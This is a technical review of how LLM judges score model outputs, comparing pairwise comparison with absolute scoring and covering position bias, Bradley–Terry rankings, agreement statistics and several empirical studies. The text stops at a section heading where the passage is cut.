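# Comparison, Anchors and Human Agreement in Scoring by LLM Judges

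## LLM judges, their verdicts and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate outputs, usually those of other models. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check an answer against a key, as with essays, summaries or open-ended conversation. People can grade these, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of whether a strong model could replace human graders. LLM judges now rank models on leaderboards, supply training signals for new models and monitor commercial products.

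A judge can give its verdict in several forms. In one of that study's sample tasks, a chatbot has to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge reads the post on its own and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the post beside one by a second chatbot and says which is better or declares a tie. In a third arrangement, the judge compares every chatbot's post with the same fixed post.

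An anchor is a reference point that stays the same while the outputs under test change. In the automatic benchmark *Arena-Hard*, the anchor is a set of answers from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes how a different version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with that set. An anchor can also be a written description of what deserves a 7, a reference answer or a graded example. These can help a judge give more consistent numerical scores, so anchors can be used in both scoring and comparison.

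Researchers disagree about which form of verdict is the most reliable and how far agreement among human raters limits what a judge can achieve. Zheng and colleagues noted that each form has drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (6 models make 15 pairs, 20 make 190), whereas single scores may miss small differences and may shift when someone replaces the judge model.

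Much of the evidence comes from two sources introduced in the same study. One is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, and 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that opened in April 2023. A visitor writes any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site uses the votes to rank models on a widely cited leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, had gathered more than 3 million votes.

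### Random error and bias

Random error makes a judge return different verdicts when given the same prompt again. Bias is error in the same direction each time, such as a steady preference for longer answers. Repeating the prompt and combining the verdicts reduces random error but not bias.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured instability by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, so if 43 of 50 runs favour the same answer, the flip rate is 14%. It averaged 13.6%, but was zero for about three in ten questions, above 20% for about as many, and 56% for one. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which makes instability more likely, and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips may come from position rather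 than chance.

Repeating the questions changed fewer verdicts in a larger test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each of 439 preference questions twice to five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and to two older models. Between 2% and 9% of each newer model's verdicts changed the second time, compared with 4% and 5% for the two older models, so the newer models were not more consistent as a group.

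A majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, although the hardest questions did not reach that probability even with 50 runs. Adding runs does not remove a bias that they all share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar limit for juries, in which several model calls vote on one item. The size of the jury mattered less than how much its members' mistakes overlapped.

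*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the clearest examples of judges that are consistent but biased. The study tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself most often across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it also had the largest position bias. Norman and colleagues measure that bias by presenting every pair of answers in both orders and taking the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first. The distance was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 0.002 for the least biased judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

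Random error can also look like bias. Suppose a judge changes 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers swap places, but also changes 9 of 100 when the comparison is repeated with the answers in the same order. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the second number from the first and call the remainder, here 6 in 100, the excess. The subtraction keeps random error from being counted as bias, though it can slightly understate a bias because a chance reversal sometimes undoes one that the swap caused.

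### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the output shown first, or the one shown second. It is the best-known bias in pairwise comparison, and absolute scoring avoids it because the judge sees only one output. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice to get pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.

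The usual remedy, which dates from the same study, is to give the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Zheng and colleagues also mention judging each pair only once, in random order, and relying on the errors to even out over many pairs.

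How much bias the remedy has to correct depends on the judge and the pairs. Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 in 100 for their five judges from 2026, against 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) report much more worrying results in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles on science, held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, and made four judges choose between the summaries without allowing ties. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

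In that experiment, the bias favoured the summary printed next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. When the article came last, the second summary had the advantage. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as a fallback that judges use when they have to choose but find little difference in quality.

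The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Zarei and colleagues tested judges that are older or smaller than those in the 2026 group, and the summaries these judges compared are near-paraphrases of each other. Their reversal rate also includes ordinary random error, which the excess leaves out. The most likely explanation is that position bias has become small in the newest judges on ordinary pairs but persists in close calls. Close calls are common when strong models compete, so the double check is still useful.

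Recording a tie when two calls to the judge give conflicting verdicts requires the extra call and can also lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) applied this rule to adversarial pairs from the benchmark LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better, and accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points. One of two conflicting verdicts on such a pair is right, and the tie discards it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) consider a tie correct if the answers differ only in presentation, but say it loses information if human raters have confirmed a real, moderate gap, as when one answer omits a step of its reasoning.

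Letting the judge declare a tie itself does not reliably make its verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers either. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to their basic prompt, the share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order rose in six of eight settings, often because the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

### Ordering, placement and the Bradley–Terry model

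Suppose a judge scores three answers 4, 6 and 7, and a teacher scores the same answers 6, 8 and 9. They agree completely on the ordering, or how the answers rank against each other, but disagree on the placement of every answer, or where its score sits on the scale. This disagreement is acceptable to someone choosing between two chatbots, but not to someone who releases only answers that score 7 or more, because the teacher would pass two of the three answers and the judge only one.

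Human voters can become more likely to reject both answers without changing how often they prefer the stronger model. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) took 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

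In their explanation, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some threshold of acceptability, and otherwise picks the better one. If the threshold rises as people get used to better models, or if people notice more flaws, rejections increase but the order of the two answers stays the same. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference for each month, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An anchor likewise keeps placements stable when the rater's standard changes. The voters were people, so these results don't show whether an LLM judge's scale drifts in a similar way.

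Pairwise votes do not come with scores attached, and a leaderboard needs scores. The standard conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model i a strength s_i and predicts the outcome of a meeting from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two equally strong models each win half of their comparisons. If model A has a strength of 2 and model B a strength of 1, the difference is 1 and A should win 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of their comparisons. A should beat a model C with a strength of 0 about 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The formula thus assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

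Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site estimates strengths from votes. The procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, giving extra weight to votes on pairs that the site seldom shows so that popular match-ups do not dominate. Earlier versions of the leaderboard used Elo ratings, known from chess, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry strengths for their better statistical properties.

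The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between models' strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves all predictions unchanged, so the site has to set one model's strength to zero to get definite numbers. The scores therefore rank the models and show how far apart they are, but no score means "good enough", because a group of excellent models and a group of dreadful ones could have identical scores.

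### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually evaluate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, and the result depends heavily on the statistic used to measure agreement.

Percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 66% of the time when ties were included and 85% of the time when they were excluded. Two judges voting at random would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without them. Agreement also depends on the choice of human reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of the experts on 51%.

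Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, depends on how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each pass 82.4% of answers and fail the rest, but assign those labels at random without reading, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.824 × 0.824 and both fail it with probability 0.176 × 0.176, so p_e is about 0.71. If they agree on 85% of answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

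Norman and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa for their 21 judges. A judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. If chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one third, as they estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The reported kappa is lower because the 85% leaves out all pairs that the human raters called a tie, while the kappa evidently covers all three labels, including ties. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. On this reckoning, about 20 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 come from including ties, and about 17 come from correcting for chance.

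When raw agreement and kappa are calculated on the same items, the gap between them is smaller, but kappa is still considerably lower. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. The healthcare review cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each pass 98 of 100 answers, and each fails two that the other passes. They agree on 96 answers, but chance would give about 96.1 agreements, so kappa is slightly below zero. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in RewardBench, a set of pairs that each contain one preferred and one rejected answer. The standard software always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always the same and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. After they shuffled the order, kappa ranged from 0.616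 to 0.898. For imbalanced labels, Zhao and colleagues report raw agreement along with Gwet's AC1 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa, two alternatives that are less prone to this problem.

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can also handle more than two raters and missing data. On a numerical scale, it can treat a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9, whereas plain kappa counts both equally as mismatches. The two measures are nearly equal for two raters and unordered labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench in the study by Norman and colleagues, has a kappa of 0.511 and an alpha of 0.506.

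The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from the raters or from noise. Yagubyan had each judge score the same answers 50 times from 1 to 10 and obtained an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so measurement error accounted for 42% and 23% of the variation, respectively. Nearly all the answers were good, with averages above 9. A narrow range of quality lowers the ICC, so the same judges would probably have higher ICCs on answers of more varied quality.

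An ICC can describe a single rating or the mean of several, and the mean is always more reliable. By the standard formula, averaging three runs would raise an ICC of 0.58 to about 0.81. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reports both values for its human reviewers and treats them as the upper limit for any judge, though others dispute this.

Rank correlations measure only how similarly two raters order the items. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two raters' ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both run from −1 to 1. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 80 answers for faithfulness to their sources, with a Spearman correlation of 0.42 and a Kendall's tau of 0.38. Ignoring equal scores, a tau of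 0.38 means that the two judges put about 69% of pairs in the same order and 31% in opposite orders. Their average scores were almost identical, at 0.879 and 0.860, even though they agreed only moderately on the ordering.

By contrast, a judge that marks every answer two points below the human grade gets every score wrong, yet both rank correlations and the Pearson correlation are perfect. *BenGER* therefore also reports the average size of the errors, in grade points, and a kappa for the pass/fail decision, which a constant offset can seriously distort.

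Agreement also depends on whether one compares single verdicts or rankings of whole systems. Zarei and colleagues calculated kappa for each pair of their four judges on individual comparisons of summaries, and the values ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. The four judges still ranked the summarising models in broadly similar order.

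## The case for comparing outputs directly

Advocates of pairwise comparison hold that people, and by extension LLM judges, can tell which of two things is better more reliably than they can place one thing on a scale. Someone marking essays out of 10 needs a stable idea of what deserves a 7 and has to keep to it from the first essay to the last, which isn't necessary when picking the better of two essays. If the goal is a ranking, they say, the judge should only pick the better output in each pair, and a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model should turn those choices into scores.

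### Thurstone's law

The theory behind this argument comes from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who wanted to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens several times may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies around a typical value. This variation almost never reverses the verdict when two specimens differ greatly in quality, but it often does when they are close. The share of verdicts that each specimen wins therefore indicates how far apart they are.

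The law puts this into a formula:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make. The share of verdicts for the first specimen determines x₁₂, which is 0 if the share is 50% and 1 if it is 84%. The last term, r, is the correlation between the errors in two impressions formed in the same comparison. In the simplest version, r is zero and both standard deviations equal one unit, so a specimen that wins 84% of the time lies √2 (about 1.4) units above the other. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but uses a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal curve.

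Thurstone showed that comparisons alone are enough to build a scale, but he did not test whether comparing is more reliable than rating. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he stressed that the law needs no physical measurement and still "provides formal checks of internal consistency". For example, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C.

He also described two effects on r. A person in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the two errors rise together and r is positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for simple stimuli such as weights and shades of grey, and slight for complex ones such as handwriting.

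### Shared error and rounding

The case for comparing outputs directly depends largely on the fact that a judge can be more generous in one call than in another. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 7.0 and 6.6, and a judge scores them in separate calls, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 0.5. The gap between the two scores averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so the better answer gets the higher score about 71% of the time.

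Now suppose the judge reads both answers in one call. Its impression of each answer is as uncertain as before, but most of the error comes from how strict the judge is in that call, which raises or lowers both impressions together. The error specific to each answer has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The shared error cancels when the judge compares the answers, so the standard deviation of the gap falls to √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and the better answer wins about 92% of the time. This corresponds to an r of 0.84 in Thurstone's formula. If contrast dominated instead and r were −0.5, the better answer would win only about 68% of the time, less often than with separate scoring.

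Separate scoring could also reach 92%, but the judge would have to score each answer about six times and average the results. That takes about twelve calls, while the comparison takes one, or two if the judge also sees the answers in the opposite order.

Comparison has this advantage only because it removes error that varies between calls. A judge's constant leniency doesn't change the order of the answers under either method.

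Differences in leniency cause trouble when different raters score different items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality on a five-point scale, and their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time and another 81%. An item given to a strict expert would look worse than it is. When a rater compares two items, the same strictness applies to both. The experts' rankings were also closer to the group's consensus when they compared items (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923) than when they scored them (0.714 to 0.870).

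Rounding can also hide which of two answers is better, even if the judge assesses both correctly. If the judge gives whole numbers, 7.0 and 6.6 both become 7. A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values.

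Landesberg then used both methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers and checked the results against a stored reference score for each answer. Scoring produced a tie on 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. On a scale where 0% is choosing at random and 100% is always choosing the better answer, scoring reached 21.1% and comparison 61.2%. Most of the gain came from pairs that scoring had left tied. In 3,662 of those pairs, one answer had a higher reference score, and comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between many answers that it had scored equally.

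These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of comparison, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to spot. Landesberg also warns that comparison did not always help when the judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget, and that it can amplify a judge's biases.

Ties can reduce a stronger judge's accuracy more than a weaker one's. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two models, Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, on descriptions from a reinforcement learning task in which the true value of each situation was known. Flash ranked the descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so about half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when it ranked the descriptions in a group. Every method was close to chance when two situations were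 almost equally valuable, so comparison can recover a difference lost to rounding only if the judge can detect it.

### Experiments with human raters

One objection to comparing outputs directly is that scores should contain at least as much information, since anyone who has scores can check which is higher, whereas a comparison doesn't show the size of the difference. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. In each, 100 workers answered the same questions in one of two randomly assigned forms. Some gave a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the others said which of two numbers was larger. Shah and colleagues then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons.

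Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from numbers. For areas of circles it was 6% and 18%, and for people's ages 13% and 17%. The difference was smallest for rating advertising taglines, where the rates were 29% and 31%. That task had no correct answers, so its error rate is the share of verdicts on which workers disagreed. Workers also finished the comparison version of every task faster. The objection fails because it assumes that people compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they do not.

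Comparisons can have a lower error rate per answer and yet be the worse method, because each one provides only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the error from comparing outputs and the error from scoring them shrink at the same rate as the number of answers grows. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy the individual answers are, and they recommend measuring this on a small sample first.

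In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers per method into numerical estimates. Comparison gave the better ordering each time. It roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, but for counting spelling mistakes the two methods were practically equal, at 0.350 for scoring and 0.358 for comparison. The way they measured error favored comparison, because they first rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which supplied the two endpoints that comparisons alone cannot provide.

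The best-known study in language research used a variant in which raters see four items at once. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. One group of crowd workers rated each term from −4 to 4. Another group saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs. If A is most positive and D is most negative, only the order of B and C is unknown. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative. Each method used about 64,000 annotations.

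Kiritchenko and Mohammad had no true values to check against, so they measured reproducibility. They randomly split each method's annotations into halves, computed a ranking from each half and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference is small, but best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations. The gap was much wider on difficult items, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

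The study also provides direct evidence of the kind of error that comparison is supposed to remove. Workers rated 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different rating the second time in 37% of cases. In those cases, the two ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. Changes were more common after longer intervals.

One weakness is that the two methods require different amounts of work per annotation. A worker has to read four terms to make a best-worst choice and only one to give a rating, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the difference in effort. Reproducible rankings can also be wrong in the same way each time. Shah and colleagues' experiments with known answers are stronger evidence on whether the results are correct.

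Smaller studies have also found advantages to comparing. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed with each other more often, and worked faster, when they compared image captions than when they rated them. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found that, with a similar number of tasks, comparisons produced labels as good as or better than a majority vote, depending on how subjective the question was. It also found that, with randomly chosen pairs and Elo ratings, the number of comparisons needed for a given quality grew roughly in proportion to N log N for N items, far more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

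### Early tests of LLM judges

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) was the first broad test of whether the same holds for language models. It used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards, and four datasets with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and sentences generated from data. Each model either scored every text from 1 to 10 or compared every pair of texts for the same input, in both orders. Liusie and colleagues then ranked the texts by the share of comparisons they won.

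Comparisons matched human ratings much more closely than scores did. On SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, coherence scores from the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5 had a Spearman correlation of 0.145 with the human ratings, while its comparisons reached 0.512. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation was 0.099 with scores and 0.409 with comparisons. The small FlanT5's comparisons also did better than ChatGPT's scores on three of four qualities.

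Part of the gap came from the crude scoring method. Liusie and colleagues also tested G-Eval, which gives the model detailed instructions and averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a probability of 60% to a 7 and 40% to a 6, the result is 6.6 rather than a whole number. With G-Eval, the larger Llama 2 reached 0.532 for coherence, higher than with comparison, but comparison was still better on the other three qualities. The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better with G-Eval on three of the four.

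Comparison also had failures. When FlanT5 judged whether a sentence matched the data behind it, scoring achieved a correlation of 0.385 and comparison only 0.128. Position bias was severe too, and in one setting a judge chose the first summary only 13% of the time. Liusie and colleagues corrected this by shifting the probability threshold for a win until each position won half the time. For the most biased model, this raised the average correlation from 0.447 to 0.485.

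Results on podcast summaries suggest that the advantage of comparison can be larger for individual texts than for averages over many. On individual summaries, the correlation for the smaller Llama 2 rose from 0.026 with scores to 0.374 with comparisons. When Liusie and colleagues averaged over all podcasts to rank the summarising systems, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.885 and 0.882. Averaging over many texts removes much of the random error that makes single scores unreliable. But the larger Llama 2 still did better with comparisons after averaging, with a correlation of 0.971, compared with 0.800 for scores.

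Other tests of weak judges have found similar gaps. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.183 with the true difficulty when it judged each question alone and 0.404 when it compared questions. The gap was wider in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), where Llama 3.1 8B graded essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human grades was 0.021 with scores and 0.633 with comparisons. Agreement was measured with a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, so it reflects where the grades fall on the scale as well as their order. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes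 the advantage of comparison in its own data entirely to where the grades fall.

Evidence on stronger judges comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which attorneys evaluated answers to legal tasks. The researchers had set the answers' order of quality in advance. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that the attorneys recovered this order almost perfectly when they compared answers, but barely when they scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. GPT-5.4 also recovered the order better by comparing. Its ordering had a correlation with the attorneys' of 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics.

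The rubrics were partly to blame. They deducted points for certain faults, and in GPT-5.4's grading these deductions offset the extra points that better answers earned. Without the deductions, the rubric scores recovered the order much better. *SoK* also cites a study of US law exams in which a judge that compared answers using a rubric did only as well as one that graded each answer against it. A poor rubric can therefore make comparison look better than it is.

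### Comparisons checked against correct answers

All the evidence on LLM judges so far depends on human ratings, reference scores or an intended order. A judge could also win agreement by favouring answers that merely look good, as human raters sometimes do. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. The questions come from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult academic questions), SimpleQA (fact recall), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning). Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice benchmarks so that models had to write out an answer.

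They then ranked between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark in three ways. The first ranking used accuracy and served as the standard. For the second, a judge without access to the correct answers saw two models' answers to a question and chose the one it was more confident in. The Bradley–Terry model was then used to estimate each model's strength from these choices. For the third, direct grading, the same judge saw one answer at a time and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

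With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the comparison ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. The fifth, SimpleQA, was harder because gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of its questions correctly. Comparison still put just 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, against 38.2% for direct grading. A judge can therefore rank models fairly well on questions it cannot answer itself.

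The advantage did not hold for every judge. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the accuracy ranking, first averaged over all five benchmarks and then for SimpleQA alone.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Comparison, average | Direct grading, average | Comparison, SimpleQA | Direct grading, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
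| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Direct grading did as well as comparison, or slightly better, when the judge was good at the task. OpenAI's o3, the strongest judge, ranked the models on SimpleQA almost perfectly by grading answers one at a time. Even with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, comparison had the better average only because of SimpleQA. On each of the other four benchmarks, direct grading was ahead by 0.03 to 0.06. Direct grading also takes fewer calls to the judge. On MMLU-Pro it needed about 6,000, while comparing all pairs took about 30,000.

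The two extreme results on SimpleQA have specific causes. When a model declined to answer, Microsoft's Phi-4 marked the response incorrect 76.7% of the time, which pushed cautious models down the ranking. The comparisons avoided this problem because Remeli and Hardt had removed pairs containing such responses, so the contrast between 0.16 and −0.48 is not entirely fair to direct grading. Google's Gemma 3 was somewhat lucky. It marked 91.3% of attempted answers as correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models, which was enough to produce a good ranking.

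Remeli and Hardt also examined whether the judges were responding to appearance. In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the comparison. Rankings based on these pairs alone were still informative, with a tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason is that weaker models often keep repeating themselves after their final answer. In an experiment with o3, adding such repetition to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one of the answers was correct, the repetition had no detectable effect. Correcting for answer length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own family changed the rankings only slightly.

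These results are the strongest support for ranking models by comparing their outputs, but they apply to questions with a correct answer. They do not establish that comparisons measure quality in essays or conversation, where there is no correct answer to outweigh how good a response looks. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

Within those limits, comparison is most useful when nobody knows how good the judge is. This is common because the models under test are often stronger than the judge, and a developer without an answer key cannot tell a judge like o3 from one like Phi-4.

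### Weighting several judges by reliability

Using several judges is another way to reduce the risk of picking a bad one, but a simple average gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, also presented at ICML, estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves, without human labels. They add one number per judge, σ_k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

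P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A judge with a small σ_k is very sensitive to differences in quality. If two outputs differ in strength by 1, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 should prefer the better one with 88% probability, and a judge with a σ_k of 2 with only 62%. The procedure fits the strengths and the values of σ_k that together best explain all the judges' probabilities. A judge whose preferences fit no common ranking gets a large σ_k and has little influence on the result.

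Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. On SummEval, averaging the judges' probabilities gave a correlation of 0.452 with the human ratings. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the probabilities raised the correlation to 0.494, and weighting the judges raised it to 0.505. On a dataset of dialogue responses, weighting improved on the ordinary model for three of four qualities. The judges' estimated reliabilities correlated fairly well (0.72) with their actual performance on SummEval, and were higher for judges that seldom contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

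The best single judge, Google's Gemma 2 9B, achieved 0.504 on SummEval, so the weighted jury was no more accurate than its best member. Its benefit is that a developer does not need human ratings to identify that member. The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible verdicts, which restricted Qian and colleagues to open models. It also cannot correct a bias that most of the judges share. If they all prefer longer answers, their verdicts will be consistent with each other, and the method will count that consistency as reliability.

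## The case for scoring each output alone

Comparing two outputs cancels out whatever they have in common, along with the judge's strictness in that call. The differences remain, and some of them have nothing to do with quality. Advocates of absolute scoring argue that a judge shown two answers together bases its verdict on the most visible difference, such as a more confident tone, even when the prompt tells it to assess something else. A judge shown only one answer has no such difference to rely on and has to score the answer against the criterion.

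Suppose a judge has to assess only whether answers follow formatting instructions, and two answers follow all of them. Both deserve a 6, but one has a confident tone that adds 0.2 to the judge's estimate. If the judge scores them separately in whole numbers, 6.0 and 6.2 both become 6 and the tone has no effect. If it compares them, only the tone separates them, so the confident answer always wins, apart from random error. If seeing the answers together also made the judge give more weight to tone, so that the 0.2 grew to 1 or more, a confident answer could beat one that follows the instructions better.

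### Distracted evaluation

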